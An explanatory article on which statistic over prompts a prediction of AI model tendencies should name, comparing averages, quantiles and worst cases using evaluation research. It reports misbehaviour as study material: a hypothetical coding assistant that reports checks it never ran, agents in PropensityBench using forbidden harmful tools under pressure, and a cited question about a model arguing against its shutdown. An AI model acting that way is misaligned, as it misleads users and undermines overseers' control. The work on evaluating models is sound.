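# Which summary statistic over prompts a prediction of AI behaviour should name

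## What must a prediction about an AI model's tendencies specify?

A propensity is how likely an AI model is to behave in a given way, such as making up a legal citation or agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong, under stated conditions. A capability is what the model can achieve given suitable prompts, tools and attempts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, and describes its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may be able to write a persuasive fraudulent letter but rarely do so when asked.

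The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". It lists ten, including a tendency to hallucinate, discriminatory bias, lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems. The list does not give a rate or a population of prompts for any of them. Without both, a statement such as "this model rarely deceives its users" has no definite meaning. The chance of misbehaviour varies between prompts, often by a factor of thousands or more, so a single rate for a model summarises many different rates, and there are several defensible ways to calculate it.

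### The probability for a single prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a long document with a request, and the developer often puts standing instructions (a system prompt) before it. The model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because of this random selection, called sampling, the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and compliance the next.

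For a prompt x, let p(x) be the probability that one response sampled on x shows the behaviour of interest. If B(o) equals 1 when a response o shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not, then

p(x) = P[B(o) = 1], where o is a response sampled on x.

The quantity goes by several names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) call it the latent failure probability in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. Broadwater and Broadwater specify that the number holds only for a fixed model, fixed sampling settings and a fixed grader, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a response shows the behaviour. The choice of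 grader matters because graders can disagree. When one of the two authors scored 200 responses without seeing the automatic grader's labels, the author and the grader agreed on 80.0% of them.

An evaluator can't observe p(x) directly, so they sample N responses and count the failures. A count of zero is weak evidence that p(x) is zero, because a prompt with failure probability p yields N clean responses with probability (1 − p)^N. A prompt that fails one time in five has about a 33% chance of showing no failures in five samples, and one that fails one time in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of showing none in 10,000 samples.

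Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one response per prompt. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, without trying to trick it. When the model always chose the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one. Some of that rise could come from grader errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would, over that many samples, mark 63% of safe prompts as failing. But the same grader found harmful responses to only 17.9% of the requests when the model was Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain all of the 74%, unless the grader errs far more often on Llama's responses than on Olmo's.

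### Which prompt arrives, and which response comes back

Suppose a deployed model misbehaves one afternoon. A particular user had to send a particular prompt, out of everything that users might have sent, and the sampling had to land on a bad response rather than one of the good ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of chance as data noise (which question the evaluator happens to draw) and prediction noise (which answer the model happens to give). Their variances add up to the total. For a behaviour that either occurs or does not, the sum reads:

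total variance = variance of p(x) across prompts + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over prompts.

An evaluator can reduce prediction noise by averaging many samples per prompt, but this does not reduce data noise, which arises because another equally good set of prompts would have given a different result.

The probability of failure can differ enormously between prompts that look equivalent to a reader. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the wording more effective. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated p(x) of about 1 in a million, while the most harmful of its 25 rewordings had a p(x) of 0.19. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings favours a large gap, and 10,000 plain samples could not have confirmed the low figure, which the researchers estimated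 by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. Yet even if the original question failed one time in 10,000, the rewording would have raised the probability nearly two-thousandfold.

### An invented population of prompts

The statistics are easiest to compare when every p(x) is known. That is never true of a real model, so the example here is an invented coding assistant that occasionally reports running a check it never ran. Its prompts fall into the classes below, and all prompts within a class have the same p(x).

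| Class of prompt | Share of real use | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: a routine request | 98.98% | 1 in 10 million |
| Pressured: the user insists on a result by a deadline | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Trap: the checking tool is broken and the user asks for its output | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| Adversarial: one contrived text, found by a deliberate search | none | 0.95 |

An adversarial prompt has a p(x) like any other prompt, even if no user ever sends it. Jones and colleagues warn that a search optimised to find a behaviour can turn up instances too rare to occur in practice.

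### The candidate statistics

Every summary of p(x) needs a prompt distribution, which is a stated population of prompts with weights w(x) that sum to 1. The test-set mean averages p(x) over the prompts in a test, usually with equal weights. The usage-weighted average weights each prompt by how often it occurs in real use, so it equals the long-run share of responses that show the behaviour.

The upper quantile, Q(n), is the level of p(x) that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, so Q(100) is the 99th percentile and Q(2) is the median. When many prompts share one value, as in the invented population, there may be no level that exactly one prompt in n reaches. Q(n) is then the highest level that at least one prompt in n reaches. The exceedance fraction starts from a threshold τ instead and gives the fraction of prompts whose p(x) is above it. Both measures come from Jones and colleagues,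 who call the exceedance fraction the "behavior frequency".

A quantile doesn't show how high p(x) gets beyond it. The tail average takes this into account, because it is the mean of p(x) over the worst stated fraction α of prompts. Financial analysts use the same construction for losses and call it expected shortfall. The worst case is the highest p(x) over a stated set of prompts S, or the highest that a stated search finds.

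Aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once in n responses. For n given prompts with one independently sampled response to each, it is 1 minus the product of each response's chance of not showing the behaviour. When the prompts are independent draws from real use, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − A)^n, where A is the usage-weighted average chance of the behaviour per response. Because aggregate risk depends on n, a prediction of it must state n.

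Applied to the invented assistant, the definitions give the following.

| Statistic | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Q(2) | 1 in 10 million |
| Usage-weighted average | Σ w(x) p(x) | 4.1 in 100,000 |
| 99th percentile | Q(100) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tail average, worst 1% of use | (1/α) Σ w(x) p(x) over the worst α | 4.1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99th percentile | Q(10,000) | 0.2 |
| Exceedance fraction, τ = 0.01 | Σ w(x) over prompts with p(x) > τ | 1 prompt in 5,000 |
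| Test-set mean, equal numbers of ordinary, pressured and trap prompts | (1/m) Σ p(x) over the m test prompts | 6.7% |
| Worst case over prompts in real use | max p(x) over S | 0.2 |
| Worst case found by search | max p(x) over the prompts searched | 0.95 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 responses in real use | 1 − (1 − A)^n | 4.0% |

All of these figures are true of the same model. The exceedance fraction is a fraction of prompts, and the aggregate risk applies to a batch of responses. Even among the figures that give a chance of misbehaviour per response, the largest is 9.5 million times the smallest.

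Most people mean the usage-weighted average when they speak of a model's rate. Per 100,000 prompts, about 0.01 failures come from ordinary prompts, 0.1 from pressured ones and 4 from traps. Trap prompts are 0.02% of use but account for 97% of the failures. A user who catches the assistant inventing a check and resends the identical prompt will therefore see it do so again about one time in five. A different assistant with a p(x) of 4.1 in 100,000 on every prompt would have the same average but would almost never repeat the failure on a second try. Someone deciding whether to repair a handful of situations or retrain the whole model would want to know which of the two assistants they had, and they can't tell from the average.

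The test-set mean of 6.7% is some 1,600 times the usage-weighted average, though both are computed correctly. They differ because the test contains far more traps than users' prompts do, which may well be deliberate, since a test without traps would find nothing. With ten traps among a hundred prompts the mean would have been about 2%, and with fifty about 10%. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that evaluations of propensity often collapse behaviour into one summary statistic that depends on the benchmark's mixture of situations.

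More careful statistics alone will not turn a test result into the rate in actual use. *New Report*, a February 2026 account by the US standards institute NIST of its publication AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators who report one average often don't say which they mean. The uncertainty differs, because only estimates of generalized accuracy have to allow for chance in which questions went into the test. The distinction also applies to misbehaviour, but "similar questions" means similar to those in the test. If the 6.7% comes from a test that is one-third traps, the wider universe is one-third traps too, and the generalized rate is again about 6.7%.

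Romero-Alvarado and colleagues want to avoid such summaries altogether. They treat a propensity as a hidden level, such as a degree of risk aversion, and give each task a band of levels within which the model is likely to succeed, because both too much and too little caution can hurt. Levels they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is an advantage when the mix of tasks changes. But their formula gives a probability for each task, so a forecaster who wants to say how often something will happen still needs a summary, and must decide which tasks to count and how to weight them.

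### Why the statistic has to come before the result

Suppose that before the invented assistant is released, an optimist predicts it will report checks it never ran less than once in 1,000 times, and a pessimist predicts more than once in 100. Neither names a statistic. After the measurements are made, the optimist can cite the median, the usage-weighted average and the 99th percentile, while the pessimist can cite the test-set mean, the 99.99th percentile and the worst case. All of these figures are accurate, so nobody can tell from them which of the two understood the model better.

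This can happen even when both forecasters are honest. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. The versions differed in choices such as the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers who reported only one version could have concluded that language models anchor as people do, that they do not anchor, or that they do the reverse. Vaccaro proposes preregistration, a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before any data exist.

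Committing to an analysis in advance is a weaker safeguard for language models, because anyone can first try the analysis on an existing model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing now and running the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two labelling tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other.

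Nobody can tune prompts against an unreleased model that does not yet exist, but a forecaster could still choose the summary statistic after seeing the results. Thomas and colleagues address this problem in their preregistration template, where they ask researchers to write a formula for the exact quantity they will compute from the model's outputs. Their tasks were labelling peer reviews and food diaries, not predicting misconduct, but the same problem and solution apply here. A forecaster may name several statistics, provided that each has its own predicted value recorded before the model's release.

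A prediction must also specify the behaviour and its grader, the model's settings, whichever of n, τ, α or S the statistic requires, and, most importantly, the prompt distribution. Without the distribution, "the 99th percentile of p(x)" is ambiguous. For the invented assistant, it is 1 in 10,000 over real use and 0.2 over the test with equal numbers of each class.

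## Why do capability tests take the best result over prompts when predictions of tendency need not?

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do usually try many prompts and report the best result. This suits a claim about ability, since one good prompt is enough to show that the model has it. A prediction of tendency is about how the model behaves when nobody has chosen the prompt to produce the behaviour. For the hypothetical coding assistant, the highest chance of a made-up check is 0.95, but that is on a contrived text that no user sends. The average weighted by usage is 4.1 in 100,000.

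### A capability claim asserts that a good prompt exists

In a typical capability test the prompt has two parts: a question, and surrounding text that tells the model how to go about answering it. The surrounding text may ask for step-by-step working, describe the available tools or fix the format of the answer. Evaluators average over the questions, because an ability such as graduate-level chemistry should cover all of them, but they take the maximum over the surrounding text. If s(t) is the share of questions that the model answers correctly with text t, and T is the set of texts under consideration, then

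capability = max s(t), over all t in T.

Suppose a model correctly answers 30% of a set of chemistry questions when given only the question, and 85% when also asked to show its working. The average, 57.5%, is of little use, because a chemist who knew about both prompts would always use the better one. The 30% score also doesn't show that the model is less capable than the 85% score suggests. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators that a prompt that works badly on a given model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

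*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task, such as identifying a class of security flaws, as conclusive proof that the model has the ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because another prompt might have worked. The best score an evaluator has found is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

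The best prompt also matters in practice because people share it. Once a user finds wording that raises the score from 30% to 85%, they can post it online, and a developer can build it into a product whose users never see it. Use then shifts towards that prompt, so today's maximum is a reasonable forecast of ordinary performance later.

Evaluators call the search for such prompts elicitation, and it covers much more than wording. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists giving the model access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator who tried only a plain question could miss much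 of what a skilled or malicious user would later find.

The maximum score depends on which attempts are counted. The Institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A novice with one afternoon will get a lower score from the model than a funded team will, and both scores are accurate. A claim that the model can do X therefore means that it can do X for someone able to make a certain amount of effort, and a careful evaluator states how much. The Network also notes that elicitation does not always aim at the upper limit. An evaluator who wants to know how reliable a model is for typical customers should test it under typical conditions and report a mean.

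The lower bound also does little to show that a model can't do something. That would require showing that no prompt in T succeeds, and no evaluator can try them all. The best available evidence is a determined search that failed. That evidence is stronger if the testers had an advantage over later users, such as a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. Refusals are especially misleading because a model that declines a task gets the same score as a model that can't do it. The Network mentions rewording prompts to reduce refusals as a normal part of looking for the upper limit.

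### The best score can come from luck, or from the prompt

Calling the measured maximum a lower bound assumes that the measurement is sound, and searching over many prompts can make it unsound. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts on ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the model knows nothing and guesses every time. For one prompt, the chance of at least eight correct answers is

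Σ C(10, k) (1/4)^k (3/4)^(10 − k), for k = 8, 9 and 10, which is about 0.000416,

or roughly 1 in 2,400. If the guesses are independent from prompt to prompt, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 prompts scores eight or more is

1 − (1 − 0.000416)^1,000 ≈ 34%.

At least one prompt will score seven or more out of ten about 97% of the time. An evaluator who reported only the best prompt's score would credit a model that was guessing with 70% or 80% accuracy.

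Longer tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. If a model guessed on 100 questions under each of 1,000 prompts, the best prompt would typically score around 40%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Testing the winning prompt on questions that were not used to choose it solves the problem. A guessing model's score then drops back to about 25%, and its chance of getting eight out of ten again is the original 1 in 2,400.

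The Network's guidance includes this check. It tells evaluators to divide their questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported result. It says they should not look at the last set until they have finished tuning, and it describes tuning on the reported questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Splitting the questions makes the reported score less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions leaves about 50 for the final score, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

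The guidance also calls for evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded. Readers can't judge the best score without knowing how many others there were. The chance that a guessing model reaches eight out of ten with at least one prompt falls to 0.4% when evaluators try ten prompts instead of 1,000.

A search over prompts can therefore give too low a result by missing the best prompt, or too high a result by picking one that did well by luck. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh questions corrects only the second error. A single success is conclusive only if guessing is very unlikely to produce it. A working attack on a previously undescribed software flaw meets that standard, but a correct answer to a four-option question does not, since guessing is right a quarter of the time.

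A high score can also reflect the work of the prompt's author. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the answers and the model only has to copy them. Evaluators can detect this by trying the prompt on new questions. That check won't catch a prompt that teaches a general method, such as a page of instructions for solving a type of equation, and arguably it shouldn't. Anyone who has the page can get the equations solved, so the ability is real, but the score measures the model and the page together. If the page took an expert a month to write, an evaluator shouldn't present the result as something a beginner could get from the model alone. A useful test is whether someone who couldn't solve the task could have written the prompt.

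### A prompt can dictate the behaviour

For many tendencies, the highest p(x) over all possible prompts is close to 1 for every model, because a prompt can dictate the behaviour. A user who tells the coding assistant to write "all tests passed" will nearly always get that sentence. A careful grader wouldn't count it as a false report, since it misleads nobody, but a prompt that uses role-play or a false premise can often elicit a report that the grader would count. For these tendencies, the maximum can't distinguish models that often misbehave from models that rarely do.

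Suppose a second assistant differs from the invented one only in that it makes up a check on trap prompts one time in 500 instead of one time in five. The usage-weighted average falls from 4.1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in a million, a 27-fold improvement that every company using the assistant would want to know about. If the contrived text still works on both assistants, the worst case found by search remains 0.95.

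People share prompts that solve chemistry problems because they want the solutions. Users of a coding assistant have no reason to look for a prompt that makes it invent checks, and will avoid one if they find it. Sharing therefore doesn't move ordinary use towards the worst prompt, so the result on that prompt doesn't predict ordinary behaviour.

According to *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work-in-progress post from early 2024, evaluators testing capability try to get the highest result they can on a scale from failure to success, while those testing propensity usually observe the model in a "neutral" mode, without pushing it towards any particular behaviour. The post adds that a worst-case search may be more appropriate for propensities that are critical to safety, and calls it surprising that few evaluators were doing one.

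### How far instructions move a measured propensity

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured the effect of the pushing. They wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They made the questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect bias rather than lack of ability. In one, the choices are a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. A model with no colour preference should choose the yellow car, while a model that strongly favours red will choose the red one anyway.

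Twelve models answered the questions with no system prompt and then under each of seven system prompts. The prompts ranged from an "absolute and unconditional" preference in one direction, through mild preferences and no preference, to an absolute preference in the other. The researchers estimated each model's level of bias from the pattern of its answers, on a scale where 0 means no bias and the instructions run from −3 to +3. These are some of their results for colour, where positive numbers mean a preference for red.

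| Model | No instruction | Absolute blue | Mild red | Strong red | Absolute red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.76 | −2.83 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 2.85 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.02 | −2.80 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −0.06 | −2.84 | 0.34 | 2.79 | 2.85 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.11 | −2.63 | 0.93 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.28 | −1.88 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.80 |

Llama 3.3 had no measurable preference by default, but instructions moved it almost the full length of the scale in either direction. GPT-4o leaned towards blue by default, but under the strongest red instruction it scored the same as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had no default lean. The highest value the test can register is probably around 2.8, so it can't show any differences beyond that.

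The models differed in how strongly they preferred red when instructed to, but these differences had little to do with their preferences without instructions. Llama 3.2 had the strongest red preference of the twelve without instructions and one of the weakest under the absolute red instruction. Across all twelve models, the correlation between uninstructed and instructed preference was about −0.2, which is no clear relationship for so few models. The instructed maximum seems to measure how thoroughly a model follows instructions about colour, which is closer to a capability than to a preference.

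Colour is an artificial case, since few models can have been trained to resist an instruction to like red. The other tendencies were somewhat harder to shift with prompts. The correlation between the level requested and the level observed was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, but in only four of the twelve for introversion. When the prompt told Llama 3.2 to answer questions beyond its knowledge, it stayed on the cautious side, moving only from −0.57 to −0.18. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could not tell whether it resisted the instruction or was too weak a model to follow it. Either way, its highest level under these prompts was not close to the top of the scale. Whether a maximum is informative therefore needs checking, especially for tendencies that developers have trained hard against, where the maxima may differ between models.

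The experiment also complicates the idea of a neutral mode. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, at −2.79. When instructed to have no systematic preference about risk, it was mildly risk-averse, at 1.33. Even when instructed to seek risk absolutely, it scored −0.27, far less risk-seeking than with no instruction. The statistical model fitted these particular answers poorly, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a forecaster who predicts neutral behaviour has to specify whether they mean behaviour with no instruction or with an instruction to be neutral. Users may encounter neither condition, because most products put their own system prompt before the user's words.

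### The objection that neither statistic measures a tendency

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, reject the choice between averages and maxima. They argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions in the philosophical sense, as fragility is. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if struck hard enough. An engineer measures fragility by finding how the chance of breaking changes with the force of the blow. The share of glasses that broke in a particular kitchen last year would be a poor substitute, as would the fact that one glass broke under a hammer.

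In their notation, measuring a disposition means estimating

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, given the relevant features of the context, π, and the fixed properties of the system, θ. The evaluator keeps the system the same and varies the context. What separates the two kinds of disposition is which features matter. A capability depends on how demanding the task is: for arithmetic, the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. A propensity depends on incentives, such as how urgent the user's need appears, whether the prompt presents the behaviour as morally justified, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring.

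A benchmark average mixes all these conditions. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to testing a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts or a hand flinches, and reporting the tea's temperature as 62.5% because five of the eight reacted. The percentage rises when the tea is hotter, but it also depends on which indicators were used. They object that worst-case searches sample a tiny, hand-picked region of possible contexts. A successful search doesn't show whether a behaviour needs contrived provocation or would appear across a wide range of ordinary situations.

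They say that testers currently average over prompts for capabilities and search for the worst case for propensities, which is almost the opposite of what *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* describes. Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate the questions from the surrounding text, because a capability test can average over the questions and still use the surrounding text that gives the best result. The rest probably reflects different examples. Testers often use adversarial prompts to see whether a model will produce dangerous instructions, but they usually measure bias or honesty by asking a fixed set of questions and counting the biased or dishonest answers.

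The colour experiment lends the objection some support. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking had practically the same level without instructions and the same level under the absolute red instruction. But a "strong" preference for red took Qwen to 2.79, almost the top of its range, and Llama only to 1.43. The curve shows that Qwen gives way sooner than Llama, which neither the default nor the maximum would have revealed.

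Under the dispositional account, evaluators can still largely use the maximum over prompts to measure capabilities. Voudouris and colleagues suggest summarising arithmetic ability by the largest number of steps at which the model still succeeds with high probability. To find that number, an evaluator must choose how to present the sums, and a presentation that causes avoidable errors would understate the model's ability. The evaluator can use the surrounding text that gives the best result at each level of difficulty, then plot success rate against difficulty.

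For tendencies, the curve is more informative than any single number, but to predict a frequency from it, someone must weight each type of context by its share of real use. The hypothetical assistant's ordinary, pressured and trap prompts already form a simple curve, and with traps at 0.02% of use, the average rate of invented checks is 4.1 in 100,000. If another company installed the same assistant on unreliable servers, so that traps made up 1% of its use and ordinary prompts correspondingly less, the curve would stay the same but the average would rise to about 1 in 500, almost 50 times as high.

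This division of labour leaves each part of the prediction to the people best placed to make it: the curve to those who have studied the model, and the weights to those who know the customers. Only the weights need revising when the customers change. But there are two practical obstacles. First, Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory identifies which features of a context drive behaviours such as deception, and their own illustrations for arithmetic and honesty are sketches without data. Second, a curve drawn against a single feature, such as pressure, averages over everything else in the prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone could change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so even "the p(x) of prompts with high pressure" is a summary over many wordings and depends on how they are weighted.

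### When a tendency question becomes "can it be made to?"

Some predictions about tendencies are claims about whether any prompt produces the behaviour, and for those the maximum is the right statistic. The wording often shows which kind of claim a prediction makes. "This assistant rarely invents a check" is about frequency, whereas "This assistant will never invent a check, whatever the user writes" is about every prompt, so the contrived text refutes it. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* quotes an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who asked in 2023 whether a model would "ever try to convince humans not to shut it down". The word "ever" makes this a question about existence, so one clear case would answer it without showing how often to expect the behaviour.

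The argument for taking the maximum over prompts also applies to misbehaviour when people choose prompts to get it. No customer wants an invented check, but some people want a persuasive fraudulent letter. They will search for a prompt that produces one and share it, just as others share prompts that solve chemistry problems. The argument is stronger where the harm is irreversible.

Developers select prompts in the same way, but for harmless purposes. They write one system prompt and place it before every conversation, so they need to know the best behaviour that a system prompt can produce. The colour results show that this varies between models. An instruction to have no colour preference moved Gemma 3 from 1.11 to −0.22, close to neutral, but left Llama 3.2 at 1.32, about where it had started. A developer who needed an impartial model could have corrected Gemma 3 with a sentence or two,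 but would have had to try something else with Llama 3.2.

Even then, an account of the effort involved is often more useful than a plain yes. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* proposes measuring elicitation cost, which is how much steering it takes to make a behaviour appear at a given frequency. By that measure, Qwen3-4B-Thinking takes less steering towards red than Llama 3.3, although an absolute instruction works on both. A forecaster can put such a measure into a prediction, such as "no prompt that a tester writes within an hour will make the assistant invent a check more than half the time". This is still a claim about a maximum, but it covers a set of prompts that somebody could search, and a tester can refute it with one prompt. The tester should draw fresh responses to that prompt before concluding that the prediction failed, because luck can inflate the highest rate of misbehaviour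 found in a long search as much as it can inflate the highest exam score.

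## When is an average rate the right prediction, and whose prompts should it average over?

Most claims about a model's tendencies concern frequency, and the natural statistic for those is an average of p(x). Averages suit questions about volume because failures add up. If the invented coding assistant answers n prompts from real use, then

expected number of invented checks = n × A,

where A is the usage-weighted average. The formula holds however unevenly the failures fall across prompts. Ten million responses at 4.1 in 100,000 should contain about 410 invented checks, whether a few traps cause nearly all of them or every prompt carries the same small risk. A company deciding how many people to employ on complaints needs to know little else about p(x). It does need the right prompts, however. The same calculation with the 6.7% from the test with equal numbers of each class would give about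 670,000.

### Comparing models on the same test

A test-set mean is most useful when two models answer the same prompts under the same conditions. The difference between their means is then

Σ w(x) [p₁(x) − p₂(x)].

If model 1 is no more likely than model 2 to misbehave on any prompt, its mean is no higher, however the prompts are weighted. For example, the improved assistant in the previous section invents a check on trap prompts one time in 500 instead of one time in five. Its mean on the evenly mixed test is 0.07%, compared with 6.7% for the original, so the test ranks the two assistants correctly. But the test exaggerates the improvement, because the test-set mean falls 95-fold while the average in real use falls only 27-fold.

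When each model is safer than the others on some prompts, even their ranking depends on how the prompts are weighted. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. It tests models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Each of its 979 scenarios offers one tool meant to complete the task safely and another that completes it in a harmful way, which the instructions explicitly forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, so the model must keep trying, give up or break the rule.

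The researchers then apply pressure by sending up to twelve messages, from increasingly senior people, about matters such as approaching deadlines or financial losses. The model gets up to 12 turns before the first message and 12 more after each one, or 156 in all. The benchmark's default score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at least once by the end. A second score covers only the turns before any pressure, and a third covers the full sequence when the tool has a harmless-sounding name. Here are the results for seven of the twelve models, all from 2024 or 2025.

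| Model | No pressure | Up to maximum pressure | Maximum pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest score of the twelve models without pressure and the second-highest with it. Suppose a company is choosing between Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, and a fraction λ of its tasks come with the whole sequence of pressure messages and the rest with none. Gemini would fail on 3.7% + 74.1λ% of tasks and o3-mini on 15.6% + 17.6λ%. These rates are equal when λ is about 0.21, so Gemini is safer if less than about a fifth of tasks involve such pressure. Renaming the tool can also reverse a ranking.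 o4-mini scores less than half as high as o3-mini when the tool's name sounds harmful, but higher when it doesn't.

None of these columns predicts how often an agent will do harm at work, because most workplace tools function most of the time and most tasks don't come with a dozen escalating demands. Sehwag and colleagues chose the test conditions because they expected well-trained models to take harmful actions only rarely in a neutral setting. A single harmful call anywhere in 156 turns also counts as a failure, so the score is closer to the risk over a whole working session than to p(x) for one response.

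The average also depends on how subjects are weighted. The benchmark gives equal weight to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or extending itself without permission). o4-mini's 15.8% averages figures ranging from 4.3% for biosecurity to 31.3% for cybersecurity, and a security firm would care mainly about the cybersecurity figure. The public leaderboard, Scale AI's *PropensityBench* (2025), ranks the models by the maximum-pressure score alone and puts Gemini 2.0 Flash joint last. A forecaster can reasonably predict a model's place on that leaderboard, as long as nobody reads the prediction as a rate in ordinary use.

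### A mean settles early and hides where the failures are

Evaluators need few responses per prompt to measure a mean. Broadwater and Broadwater gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, collecting five responses per prompt in one run and 150 in a later one.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
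| Prompts seen to fail, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Thirty times as much sampling hardly moved the means, but it doubled the number of prompts seen to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. With N responses to each prompt, the expected value of the measured mean is the average of p(x) for any N. The expected number of prompts seen to fail is

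Σ [1 − (1 − p(x))^N],

which keeps rising as N grows, because more samples catch prompts that seldom fail.

The 7.5% figure is stable partly because the same prompts were used twice. More responses per prompt reduce only the prediction noise that Wang describes, and for Qwen the standard error from that noise is already at most 0.16 percentage points with five responses per prompt. An evaluator who wants a better average and has money left should therefore spend it on more prompts.

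Someone who wants to find which prompts fail should spend the testing budget differently. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen produced no unsafe response in five attempts, 790 produced one in the longer run. Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which ones from only the five-response results and the wording and meaning of the prompts. Of the tenth they ranked riskiest, 40.8% later failed, compared with 16.0% overall. Ranking the prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well, which suggests that failures cluster among related requests. The gain was smaller for Gemma, with 7.1% of the riskiest tenth failing, compared with 3.8% overall.

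Some of the newly discovered failures may be grader errors, which accumulate over 150 attempts. The clustering is harder to explain as grader error, unless the errors cluster too.

### Operational profiles

Long before language models existed, software engineers dealt with the difference between tests and use by writing an operational profile, which Musa (1999) defines as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In Musa's example of a telephone service, answered voice calls without a pager have a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17, and fax calls 0.15. An engineer who knows each function's failure rate can multiply it by that function's probability and add up the results to get the average failure rate in use. The "share of real use" column for the invented assistant is an operational profile with three entries.

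Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. They divide use into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into narrower kinds of task. If θ_ij is the chance of success on task type j in domain i, the overall chance of success is

Σ W_i Σ Ω_ij θ_ij,

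where W_i is the domain's share of use and Ω_ij is the task type's share of the domain.

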